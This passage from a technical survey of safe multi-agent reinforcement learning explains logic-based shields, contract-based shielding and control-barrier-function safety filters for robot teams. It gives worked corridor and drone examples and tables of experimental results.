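| Transport, 1 obstacle | 10.4 / 8.8 | 9.1 / 0.0 | 33.4 / 7.0 | 82.0 / 35.6 |
| Transport, 2 obstacles | 4.5 / 2.5 | 8.0 / 0.0 | 22.8 / 4.5 | 55.4 / 16.2 |
| Transport, 3 obstacles | 2.6 / 1.0 | 7.5 / 0.0 | 21.2 / 2.2 | 17.4 / 3.5 |
| Navigation, 4 agents | 0.9 / 0.8 | 31.3 / 4.4 | 56.6 / 32.8 | 54.7 / 43.9 |

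SafeDiSTL had the highest rate of safe success on every task, although it failed in more than 96% of episodes with three obstacles. MAPPO-Lagrangian met the constraint slightly more often than SafeDiSTL in that case and in navigation.

The third task was a traffic network in which six agents control how many vehicles enter a shared central district. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Under all three, the district spent less than 1% as much time above its vehicle limit as it did under MAPPO.

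The comparison may be flawed because SafeDiSTL's agents share one network, while those of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian have separate ones. Tests with a shared network and equal division of the cost help separate the effect of sharing from that of dividing the cost by sensitivity. With one obstacle, the equal-division versions achieved safe success in at most 5.6% of episodes, so division by sensitivity accounts for most of the gain in transport. In the traffic task, however, one equal-division version completed more trips than SafeDiSTL (79% as many as MAPPO) and kept the district within its limit almost as well as SafeDiSTL did. Dividing the cost by sensitivity evidently helps only when the agents' responsibilities differ sharply.

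The sensitivities also measure only the size of an agent's influence, not its direction, so a robot that pushes the package away from the pillar can receive as large a share of the cost as one that pushes it towards the pillar. *SafeDiSTL* lists this among its limitations, along with the need for differentiable dynamics, which are hard to obtain where machines make frequent contact with objects. The method has not been tested on real robots.

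## Shields built from a logical rule

MACPO and related methods limit an average, so a single episode can still end in a crash. A shield checks each joint action before the agents carry it out and replaces any action that could lead to a violation of a fixed rule. It can therefore guarantee safety at every step, from the first training episode onward. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to single-agent reinforcement learning, and *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended them to several agents.

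### From a rule to a set of permitted actions

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate the construction with two robots in a corridor of six cells, numbered from left to right. Robot 1 is in cell 3 and robot 2 is in cell 4. At each step, a robot can move one cell left or right, or stay. It earns 10 for reaching cell 1 or cell 6 and loses 1 for a collision.

The designer first writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Let $d$ be robot 1's cell number minus robot 2's, so $d = -1$ at the start. The rule is

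$$
\begin{aligned}
\Box\neg\Big(&(d=0) \\
&\vee \big(d=-1 \wedge ((\text{stay},\text{left}) \vee (\text{right},\text{left}) \vee (\text{right},\text{stay}))\big) \\
&\vee \big(d=1 \wedge ((\text{stay},\text{right}) \vee (\text{left},\text{right}) \vee (\text{left},\text{stay}))\big)\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\Box$ means "always", $\neg$ "not", $\wedge$ "and" and $\vee$ "or". Robot 1's action comes first in each pair. When $d = -1$, the joint actions (stay, left) and (right, stay) would put both robots in the same cell. With (right, left), they would swap places by driving through each other. The rule has to name the swap explicitly because $d$ would jump from −1 to 1 without ever being 0. Software translates the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that enters a bad state as soon as a run breaks the rule.

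The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety, which here is $d$. Two robots can occupy six cells in 36 ways, but $d$ has only 11 possible values. If every move succeeds, the new distance is $d + m_1 - m_2$, where a robot's move $m$ is 1 for right, −1 for left and 0 for stay. The abstraction can leave out rewards and most of the environment's detail. For a team of rescue robots, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest building it from low-resolution satellite images.

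The third step combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the environment, which chooses what the robots observe, and the robots, which respond with a joint action. The robots lose if the game ever reaches a bad state. An algorithm finds the states from which they can avoid losing for ever. It starts with the set $F$ of all states that satisfy the rule and repeatedly removes states that offer no way to stay in the set:

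$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{for every observation } l \text{ some joint action } \mathbf{a} \text{ gives } \delta(g, l, \mathbf{a}) \in W_k \,\}$$

Here $\delta$ gives the next state of the game. The algorithm stops when a round removes no states, and the remaining states form the winning region.

In the corridor the algorithm has little to remove, because two robots in different cells can always stay put. The algorithm matters more when robots cannot stop at once. Suppose two robots are approaching each other and can reduce their closing speed, measured in cells per step, by at most 1 each step. At distance 3 and speed 3, braking brings them to distance 1 with speed 2, and then to distance 0. The algorithm first removes the state with distance 1 and speed 2, because even full braking leads to a collision. In the next round it removes the state with distance 3 and speed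 3, two steps before any contact. From distance 4 at the same speed, the robots can stop one cell apart, so this state remains in the winning region.

The finished shield lets a joint action through if the next state is in the winning region. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few robots' actions as possible. If robot 1 chooses to stay in cell 3 and robot 2 chooses to move left into it, the shield replaces (stay, left) with (stay, stay). This changes only robot 2's action, and robot 2 receives a penalty of 1 so that it learns not to repeat the move. Six of the nine joint actions are safe when $d = -1$. When $d = -2$, the shield blocks only (right, left), which would move both robots into the cell between them.

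If a run starts in the winning region, every joint action the shield allows keeps it there, so by induction the robots never break the rule. This guarantee does not depend on what the robots have learned, so it holds during training as well as operation.

### Why one shield does not scale

A central shield has to consider every joint action. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and five agents have 3,125. The number of states grows the same way. On a map of 100 cells, two agents have 10,000 combinations of positions and five have 10 billion. A good abstraction reduces these numbers, but ElSayed-Aly and colleagues still could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

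Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how long it took to compute a central shield for a simulated line of three cars. Two of the cars were agents that had to keep a gap of between 0 and 200 m to the car in front. The researchers stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they lowered the maximum gap to 50 m, it took 78 minutes.

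ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map into blocks and give each block its own factored shield, which monitors the agents inside it. In the corridor, shield A could cover cells 1 to 3 and shield B cells 4 to 6. If robot 2 wants to move from cell 4 to cell 3, shield B must allow it to leave and shield A must allow it to join. If robot 1 is staying in cell 3, shield A replaces the pair (stay, join) with (stay, stay), and robot 2 has to wait even if shield B allows it to leave.

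This design slows traffic at the borders. A third robot in cell 5 cannot follow robot 2 into cell 4 in the same step, because shield B must allow for robot 2 being unable to leave. Each shield can monitor only a limited number of agents, and the designers have to choose the blocks by hand. Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields save little computation unless very few agents ever interact. The shields must also receive the positions and intended actions of all the robots in their blocks at every step.

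### Collisions and rewards in the 2021 experiments

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both designs on four grid maps from earlier work on robot coordination, where two agents had to reach their targets. An agent lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent, and earned 100 for reaching its target. The agents learned with CQ-learning, in which they act independently except where they detect conflicts. The table shows averages across ten runs, each with 1,000 training episodes followed by ten evaluation episodes. There were no collisions in any shielded test.

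| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

The central shield increased the reward on three of the four maps, perhaps because removing dangerous actions made learning more stable. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe the policies learned with factored shields as similar in quality, but on the MIT map these earned about half as much reward as those learned with the central shield. Unshielded agents that learned independently had the best result on that map, a reward of 77.33 with no collisions, but they averaged 72.6 collisions on the SUNY map.

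Increasing the collision penalty for the independent learners was not an adequate substitute for the shield. Some collisions remained, and on the MIT and SUNY maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

The researchers also tested factored shields with four agents that used MADDPG to learn to reach assigned targets in an open area. They rounded positions to 0.1 units to make the space discrete. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in the other, while the shielded agents never collided. In the second layout, however, the shielded agents earned less reward than the unshielded ones.

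### Shields that need no communication

The central and factored shields both depend on instant communication, because they check the robots' intended actions together before any robot moves. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis showed in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) how to split a central shield into one shield per agent that works without communication.

Each agent's shield gives it a set of actions from which it can choose freely, so every combination of the agents' choices has to be safe. The algorithm starts from one safe joint action and tries to add further actions for each agent, accepting an action only if all the new combinations are safe. In the corridor with $d = -1$, if it starts from (stay, stay), it can add "left" for robot 1, since (left, stay) is safe, but not "right", since (right, stay) causes a collision. For robot 2, it can add "right"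 but not "left", because robot 1 might stay. Robot 1 may then go left or stay, and robot 2 may go right or stay.

The result contains four of the six safe joint actions. It excludes (left, left) and (right, right), in which one robot follows the other, because they are safe only if both robots move together. If the algorithm starts from (right, right) instead, robot 1 may take any action but robot 2 must move right. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the right of way.

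Each agent must also track the shield's internal state without knowing what the others did. The method therefore assumes that all agents can observe the same safety information, such as their relative positions. The algorithm rejects any action that would leave the agents unable to determine the shield's next state from this information.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method with two agents on the same four maps, the largest of which has 10 by 23 cells. Out of 25 joint actions, the central shield permitted an average of 23.30 across its states and the decentralised shield permitted 22.07. These averages include many states in which the agents are far apart and almost every joint action is safe, so they understate how much freedom the agents lose when they meet. No collisions occurred with either shield. Unshielded agents had up to 12.3 collisions per 100 test episodes, but none on two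 of the maps when they started from fixed positions. Agents usually earned similar rewards with either shield. On the Pentagon map, however, they averaged 82.0 with the decentralised shield and 89.0 with the central one from fixed starting positions, and 80.3 and 88.4 from random ones.

Another test used two agents with momentum that could observe their relative positions but not their speeds. From random starting positions, the unshielded agents broke the safety rule about 116 times per 100 episodes and earned an average reward of 33.2. With decentralised shields, they never broke the rule and earned an average of 80.5. The shields could infer the speeds from successive positions, whereas the agents' own policies had no memory.

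*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) addresses agents that observe different things, such as two robots on opposite sides of a pillar. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in one situation and opposite actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the situations apart. They can succeed if agent 2 always chooses one fixed action and agent 1 adapts to it, but not if agent 1's action is fixed, because agent 2 cannot tell whether to match it. The method uses a solver for logical formulas to search for a workable arrangement of this kind. No algorithm can solve every case of the general problem (it is undecidable), so the method sometimes reports failure even though a shield may exist.

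*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. Its shields track every situation consistent with what an agent has observed so far and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. In one test, three agents moved at random on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles and seven free cells. Without a shield, 96.9% of runs had a collision. A permissive shield prevented all collisions, but when agents could see only one cell away, it ran out of permitted actions in 41.4% of runs, and all agents reached their targets in only 25.6%. When they could see two cells away, it ran out of permitted actions in 2.2% of runs, and all agents reached their targets in 53.3%. A stricter shield never ran out of actions, but it often forced the agents to stay where they were, and all of them reached their targets in less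 than 1% of runs.

### Contracts between agents

Decentralised shields block some safe joint actions because each agent has to allow for everything the others might do. The shields can permit some of these actions if each agent can rely on the limits that the other agents' shields impose.

Brorholt and colleagues used this idea for a line of ten cars, nine controlled by agents. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. A shield for a single car cannot keep it safe if the car behind may crash into it, because both cars then stop and the damaged car can no longer control its distance to the one in front. The researchers therefore build the shields in order from the back of the line. The rearmost car's shield guarantees that it never hits the car in front, and they rely on this guarantee when building the next car's shield. Because the cars all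 follow the same rule, one shield works for all nine agents, and it took 6.5 seconds to calculate. They observed no safety violations when they tested the trained policies.

The method only works if no two agents depend on each other's guarantees, and designers have to find suitable guarantees themselves. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the first restriction and partly automates the search. In its opening example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe combination is (1, 1). The team gets the highest reward from (1, 0). If each agent may only take actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to choose 0. A contract under which agent 2 always chooses 0 allows agent 1 to choose 1.

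The 2022 decomposition algorithm could also permit (1, 0), depending on an arbitrary starting point and agent order. If it starts from (0, 0), it permits (1, 0) only when it considers agent 1 before agent 2. If it starts from (0, 1), it excludes (1, 0), the best choice, in either order. Adalat and colleagues use the reward to choose between such options.

A contract assigns every agent a rule in temporal logic, and each agent may rely on all the others to follow theirs. This reasoning is circular and can be invalid, so the algorithm checks the whole contract at once. It first verifies that the individual rules together imply the global safety rule. It then removes states in rounds, as in the game for the central shield, but keeps a state only if each agent can be given a set of actions such that every combination leads to another remaining state. If the starting state remains, the contract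 is valid and the sets of actions become the agents' shields.

In Pressure Plate, one of the test environments, two agents can each hold a door open by standing on a plate, and a third has to run through both doors to a goal. The safety rule requires that the runner always have a way back until the team reaches the goal. A shield that allows for the others walking away must keep the runner from going through any door, so the runner never reaches the goal. The contract requires the two agents to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield lets it through.

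Before training, the software searches a limited set of possible contracts and keeps the valid ones. In a simulated line of cars, it found 22 valid contracts among 12,001 candidates, and only one of the 22 was stricter than the global rule. During training, the agents follow one contract for five or ten episodes at a time, and an algorithm chooses the next one by comparing team rewards. Switching contracts cannot break the safety rule because every available contract is valid and the agents switch only between episodes.

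Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments with two or three agents and three random seeds. In three of the environments, no ordinary decentralised shield could enforce the chosen rule. Where ordinary shields were possible, contracts raised the reward close to that of a centrally controlled team with a shield. Their line of cars had two agents, compared with nine in Brorholt and colleagues' version, so the experiments do not show that the search would remain practical for large teams.

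The agents don't need to communicate while operating, but each must know which contract is in force and be able to work out its permitted actions from its own observations. This is a weaker requirement than sharing all safety information, though it still rules out some environments.

### Errors in the rule or the model

All these guarantees are about the abstraction, and they hold in the real environment only if the abstraction covers everything that can happen there. Suppose robot 1 is in cell 5 of the corridor, robot 2 is in cell 6 next to the end wall, and both try to move right. If the abstraction leaves out the wall and assumes that every move succeeds, the distance stays at −1 and the shield allows the joint action. But in the real corridor, robot 2 hits the wall and stays in cell 6, and robot 1 drives into robot 2.

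Such errors are easy to make. Melcer and colleagues report that several versions of their abstractions contained "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones, even though their environments were simple grids with two agents. On a real robot, slipping wheels or a delayed command could cause the same problem by putting the robot in a cell that is unreachable in the model.

The rule may also be incomplete. Yang and Yoshida's tests count a collision only when two agents end a step in the same cell, so two agents may swap places by passing through each other without breaking the rule. The other grid experiments count such a swap as a collision. Shields also differ in the fallback actions available to them. In the grid worlds, a robot can usually stay where it is, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' factored shields rely on such a default action. A car on a motorway cannot stop instantly,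 and stopping may not be safe.

Making the abstraction more accurate adds states. For only two agents, Melcer and colleagues' shield had 71,130 states for the grid maps and 170,348 for agents with momentum, before they removed duplicate and unreachable states. Designers who have no usable model can try to learn a shield from data. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis propose this in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for cooperative teams whose agents can observe everything. A learned shield's guarantee is no longer supported by a model supplied in advance.

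These experiments were all in simulation, mostly in small grid worlds. Real vehicles steer and brake on a continuous scale, so a shield has no finite list of joint actions to check. Designers typically use a safety filter to adjust each command instead.

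## Safety filters in training, kept or removed afterwards

A safety filter takes the speed or acceleration that a policy proposes and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot safe. It needs a limit on how fast the robot may approach danger, and this limit usually comes from a control barrier function. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, define one for a system whose state $x$ changes at the rate $\dot{x} = F(x,u)$ under the command $u$. A function $B$ is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available command satisfies

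$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial x}\,F(x,u) + \alpha\big(B(x)\big) \ge 0 .$$

The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The inequality allows $B$ to fall quickly far from danger, where $B$ is large, but not at all at the edge of the safe set, where $B=0$. Under mild smoothness conditions, a system that starts in the safe set stays there if all its commands satisfy the inequality.

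For many robots, the command enters $F$ linearly, so the condition is a linear inequality in $u$. The filter can then find the closest safe command by solving

$$\min_{u}\; \|u - u^{\text{raw}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_c(x)^{\top} u \ge b_c(x) \;\text{ for every constraint } c,$$

where $u^{\text{raw}}$ contains the commands that the robots propose, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ come from the barrier function for constraint $c$. There is one constraint for each pair of robots and one for each robot and obstacle. Problems of this kind, with a squared objective and linear constraints, are called quadratic programs, and standard software solves them quickly. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) adds a limit on each robot's acceleration and has a central computer solve one program for the whole team. According to *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research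 on the Robotarium* (2016), a filter of this type ran up to 20 times per second on physical robots in a laboratory where outside users could test their own controllers.

### Two robots on a line

Suppose two delivery robots, each with a radius of 0.15 m, drive straight towards each other. The designer wants a margin of 0.2 m between them, so the barrier is $h = d - 0.5$, where $d$ is the distance between their centres in metres. The robots touch at $d = 0.3$, where $h = -0.2$.

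At $d = 0.9$, $h$ is 0.4. It decreases at the robots' closing speed, so with $\alpha(h) = 3h$ the condition limits that speed to $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ m/s. If both robots propose 1 m/s, they would close at 2 m/s, which is 0.8 m/s too fast. The filter therefore slows each robot by 0.4 m/s, to 0.6 m/s.

If robot 1 proposes 1.8 m/s and robot 2 only 0.2, the excess is again 0.8 and the filter again takes 0.4 off each. Robot 1 then drives at 1.4 m/s, while robot 2 has to back away at 0.2 m/s. This happens because the program minimises the total squared change, regardless of which robot caused the problem.

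After a time step of 0.05 s at the permitted speed, the gap has shrunk by 6 cm, $h$ is 0.34 and the speed limit has dropped to 1.02 m/s. Each step reduces $h$ by at most 15% of its current value, so $h$ never reaches zero.

Robots that can only change their speed gradually need a stricter condition. A common method applies the barrier condition twice, first to $h$ and then to $\psi = \dot{h} + \alpha_1 h$. With $\alpha_1 = 2$ and $\alpha_2 = 4$, two robots that close at 2 m/s with $h = 0.4$ must slow their approach by at least 8.8 m/s². If each can brake at up to 6 m/s², the filter makes both brake at 4.4 m/s². But a single robot approaching an obstacle under the same conditions would have to brake at 8.8 m/s², so no command satisfies the constraint. Garg and colleagues warn that filters with hand-made barrier functions can become infeasible in this way, because it is difficult to build motor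 limits into the function.

### Why a policy fails when the filter is switched off

A filter, like a shield, can prevent collisions from the first training episode, but a joint program for the whole team needs every robot's state and proposed command at every step. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, therefore use the joint filter only during training and then run the policy without it. The numbers in the example above are their settings.

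Simply switching the filter off after training does not work. The researchers trained three simulated robots among four obstacles with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that shifts the policy towards the actions its critic rates highly. The filter corrected every action during training, and without it the trained robots collided in 98.3% of episodes.

One reason is that the filter hides the consequences of unsafe proposals. In the example, it reduces proposals of 1 m/s each to 0.6 m/s each, and it does the same with proposals of 0.8 m/s. Both lead to the same next state and reward, so the training data don't teach the critic to rate the faster proposal lower. Gadipudi and colleagues call this action aliasing. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain no examples of how to escape from one. Once the filter is removed, a small error can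 put a robot in a situation that did not occur in training.

To deal with aliasing, Gadipudi and colleagues train the critic on the corrected actions that the robots carried out. They use implicit Q-learning, a method for learning from stored data, which also trains a network $V$ to estimate the value of the better actions in the data. Actions with values above $V$ get a weight of 0.7, and those below get 0.3. If two executed actions worth 0 and 10 occur equally often, $V$ settles at 7, because $0.7 \times (10-7) = 0.3 \times (7-0)$. With this method, training never requires the critic's estimate for an action that no robot has tried.

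The policy then learns to copy the executed actions, all of which have passed through the filter. Each action's weight is proportional to $e^{3A}$, where $A$ is the amount by which the action's value exceeds $V$, so an action with $A = 0.5$ gets about 20 times the weight of one with $A = -0.5$. Actions that the filter corrected get up to six times more weight.

Many other algorithms would have to sample a new action for every stored transition and pass it through the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues estimate that this would require solving 8,192 quadratic programs per simulation step, which would take about 3 seconds.

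The method makes up for the missing near-collisions with synthetic ones. Each update uses 256 states. In about 40% of them, which are synthetic, robots are within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and heading towards it. The rest come from the stored data, half of them with random changes to the positions and velocities. In each state, the filter corrects the command of a simple controller that drives towards the goal and sidesteps obstacles, and the policy learns to match the result. Gadipudi and colleagues call this off-support safety-filter distillation. Robots don't have to enter any of these states for the update, so the method adds no collisions to training.

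A robot that acts only on its own observations cannot copy the filter exactly, because the filter's correction depends on what the other robot proposed. The policy can still be safe if each robot keeps to half of the limit. In the example, each robot may approach the other at up to 0.6 m/s, whatever the other proposes. This rules out some safe combinations. If the robots propose 1.5 and 0.5 m/s, the joint filter allows 1.1 and 0.1, but under the split limit the first robot has to slow to 0.6.

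### From training loss to collision probability

Gadipudi and colleagues prove three bounds that connect the distillation loss to the chance of a collision. The first concerns the policy's error $e$, the distance between its joint command and the filter's answer, which distillation reduces. It limits the residual $\nu_c$, the amount by which the policy violates constraint $c$:

$$\nu_c \le \|a_c\|\, e + \epsilon_c .$$

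Here $\|a_c\|$ is $\sqrt{2}$ for a pair of robots and 1 for an obstacle or wall, and $\epsilon_c$ is the amount by which the filter's own output violates the constraint. For robots that control their velocity directly, $\epsilon_c$ is zero in the safe set. If both robots in the example drive 0.1 m/s faster than the filter allows, $e$ is about 0.14 m/s and the residual is 0.2 m/s.

The second bound shows how far such errors can push the robots past the margin. With time step $\Delta t$,

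$$h_{t+1} \ge (1 - \alpha \Delta t)\, h_t - \Delta t\, \nu_t ,$$

so if the residual never exceeds $\bar\nu$, $h$ never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$. With a residual of 0.2 m/s and $\alpha = 3$, the robots can intrude at most 6.7 cm into their 20 cm margin. Errors do not add up over time, because once $h$ is negative the filter's rule requires the robots to separate. At −6.7 cm, it requires them to do so at 0.2 m/s. A policy that misses this by 0.2 m/s holds its distance. It can hit another robot only if its residual reaches 0.6 m/s at some point. For obstacles, which have a margin of 7.5 cm, the threshold is 0.225 m/s.

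The third bound turns the average residual into a probability for each time step:

$$\Pr\big(h_c(x_t) < -\rho_c\big) \le \frac{C\;\mathbb{E}[\nu_c^2]}{(\alpha \rho_c)^2},$$

where $\rho_c$ is the margin and the average is over the states used for distillation. It depends on a coverage assumption: the deployed policy must not visit any set of states more than $C$ times as often as distillation samples it. Otherwise, a policy could match the filter well on the sampled states and badly on the ones it actually reaches.

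The resulting bound is too weak to certify a policy. For velocity-controlled policies trained with five agents and four obstacles, the root-mean-square residual was 0.05 m/s, and the measured $C$ for obstacles and walls was at most 0.83. The bound is then $0.83 \times (0.05/0.225)^2$, or about 4% per step for one obstacle. Added up over an episode, it exceeds 100% after about 25 steps, and episodes last up to 1,000. In tests, 0.7% of episodes had a collision. Measuring $C$ also requires running the finished policy, and collisions can be counted directly in those runs.

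The bounds seem to explain which policies are safer. Across 21 velocity-controlled policies, those with a lower distillation loss tended to collide less (rank correlation 0.86). The guarantee is looser for robots that control their acceleration, because the time steps add another error. In one simulated sideways approach, this error used up 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm margin. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on experiments for acceleration-controlled robots, including all the drones they flew.

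### Tests without the filter

The simulated robots moved in a 10 m by 10 m arena. In the training layout, they started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side, past obstacles near the centre. Each setting had three training seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed. Policies that could observe only nearby objects had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across velocity and acceleration control. The abstract describes these as episodes with multiple agents, but 600 of them had a single agent, so only 1,200 tested whether robots avoid each other.

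Policies that could see the whole scene did worse than those with local views. With three agents and four obstacles, they collided in 7% to 8% of episodes, always with an obstacle, because they cut through narrow gaps where the local policies waited. Because of this waiting, 5% to 7% of the agents with local views did not reach their goals in this setting. The main comparison was with CBF-RL, a method designed for single robots that also trains with a safety filter but penalises unsafe proposed actions in the reward. With several acceleration-controlled agents, policies trained with CBF-RL had collisions in 23% to 67% of episodes.

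The researchers also removed parts of their method to see which mattered. The table shows results for acceleration-controlled agents with local views, trained in a team of three with four obstacles. The researchers then ran the same policies, without further training, in teams of 16 with two obstacles.

| Training method | Collisions, 3 agents | Goals reached, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents | Goals reached, 16 agents |
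|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation (full method) | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| SAC only | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

Distillation accounts for most of the safety. Every variant that used it, including the one with SAC, had no collisions with three agents. With 16 agents, plain imitation of the filter was safer than the full method, but fewer agents reached their goals. Doubling the default weight on distillation cut collisions with 16 agents from 7.0% to 1.3% without changing the share of goals reached. Reducing the weight to a fifth of the default raised the share of goals reached with three agents to 97.9%, but 16-agent teams collided in 36% of episodes.

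In a more detailed test of team size, the policies trained with three agents had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With random starting points and goals, fewer than 1% of episodes had collisions with up to 16 agents, and 3.3% did with 20. When all the agents had to cross the centre of the circle, only teams of more than 12 had collisions. The 16-agent figures in the table presumably come from this harder layout.

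Each agent's policy took 0.6 ms per step at every team size. The joint filter took 0.3 ms for three agents and 16.9 ms for 20, which is a third of the 50 ms available per step. It slows down because the number of collision constraints grows, from 21 to 310 when there are two obstacles. This counts against a central filter, but less against filters in general, since each robot can instead run its own small filter for its neighbours.

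### Eighteen flights and one contact

Gadipudi and colleagues then flew the three-agent policies, with no filter active, on Crazyflies, small quadrotors common in research laboratories. The drones flew at a fixed height in a scaled-down copy of the training arena, at half the speed that would match the arena's scale. Most flights included stacks of buckets as obstacles. A camera-based motion-capture system tracked the drones' positions, and a laptop computed what each drone would have seen and ran its policy.

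In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. Eight of these flights used policies with a view of the whole scene, and three of the eight had only virtual obstacles. The other nine used policies with local views, seven with three drones and two with five. No two drones came closer than 18 cm from centre to centre, and their propellers touch at 13 cm.

In the remaining flight, three drones with local views had to pass a tight row of four obstacles. Two met in the central opening, and the policy commanded them to positions closer and closer together until they touched. The drones followed their commands to within 2.4 cm in 95% of measurements, so the researchers attribute the contact to the policy and not to poor flight control. The scaling may have contributed slightly, because simulated agents touch at a distance equivalent to 11 cm in the laboratory, while the real drones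 touch at 13 cm. Eighteen flights are too few to estimate a collision rate.

### When neighbours' constraints conflict

A filter that stays on during operation avoids this gap between training and use, but it must handle several neighbours at once. A robot that can avoid each neighbour individually may be unable to avoid all of them together.

Suppose three robots are in a corridor too narrow for passing. Each can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and their centres must stay at least 1 m apart. Robot 2 is standing still, while robots 1 and 3 approach it from either side at 2 m/s, each from a distance of 2.75 m. Every pair is safe when considered alone:

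- Robot 1 can brake while robot 2 moves away from it. They lose 1 m of distance, which leaves 1.75 m.
- Robots 3 and 2 can do the same in the other direction.
- Robots 1 and 3 start 5.5 m apart. If both brake fully, they lose 4 m and stop with 1.5 m between them.

But robot 2 is between the other two and needs 1 m on each side, 2 m in total. Only 1.5 m is left, so some pair must break the limit whatever the robots do.

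Control engineers use the term "leaky corner" for a region of states that lies inside the safe set of every pair of agents but outside the safe set of the whole group. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with three simulated aircraft. Every pair starts in a safe position, but the three come too close even though they all try to avoid each other. Calculating the safe set for all three together is much harder than for a pair, because the state has more dimensions and the computation grows exponentially with their number.

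Their method combines a policy that learns to stay out of crowds with a filter that handles one neighbour at a time. The filter's barrier function is the smallest distance two vehicles will ever reach if both do their best to stay apart, minus the required separation. This calculation took less than an hour on a graphics processor and only has to be done once.

Choi and colleagues also compute the same quantity for a neighbour's worst-case behaviour. This gives a conflict range, the distance beyond which a vehicle can stay safe whatever the neighbour does. For their drones, the required separation is 0.5 m and the conflict range is 1 m. If at most one neighbour is within the conflict range, the vehicle can cooperate with that neighbour while all the others keep away on their own. They prove that a safe set of manoeuvres then exists from that vehicle's point of view. Its neighbours' manoeuvres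 could still interfere with one another, so the method does not guarantee the safety of the whole group.

In operation, each vehicle's filter responds only to the neighbour with the lowest barrier value. The vehicle and this neighbour each solve the same quadratic program and carry out their own part of the solution. Each needs the other's proposed command to solve the program. Sharing these commands was easy in the laboratory because one laptop controlled all the drones.

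The training schedule is almost the reverse of Gadipudi and colleagues'. The filter is off for the first half of training so that it does not limit exploration, which means collisions can occur in the simulator. It then switches on, and the required separation grows from zero to its full value. The policy also receives a penalty, but only when more than one neighbour is inside the conflict range and approaching. Each such neighbour, at distance $d$ and approaching at speed $v$, adds $(r_{\text{conflict}} - d) \times d v$ to the penalty. With a conflict range of 1 m, two drones at 0.6 m and 0.8 m that both approach at 0.5 m/s add $0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.

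In 25 episodes in which eight simulated drones swapped places between two lines, the method never violated the required separation. A filter with a simpler hand-designed barrier function violated it in 8.8% of recorded time steps, and DG-PPO, which learns its barrier function from data, violated it in 9.1%.

Aircraft are a harder test because they cannot stop in the air. Choi and colleagues simulated air taxis over the San Francisco Bay Area that fly at 60 to 175 knots and must stay 1,500 feet apart. In one scenario, eight routes merge into one, and in the other, 16 aircraft use two crossing routes. The table shows averages over 25 episodes for three ways of training the policy.

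| Scenario | Training | Mean travel time | Time steps with too little separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, 8 aircraft | No filter, no penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% |
| | Filter only | 617.9 s | 0.042% |
| | Filter and penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% |
| Crossing, 16 aircraft | No filter, no penalty | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
| | Filter only | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| | Filter and penalty | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

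The full method shortened journeys by a third in both scenarios. It also reduced violations by more than half in the merging scenario, but hardly changed them in the crossing one. Violations never reached zero, as expected from a filter that checks one neighbour at a time.

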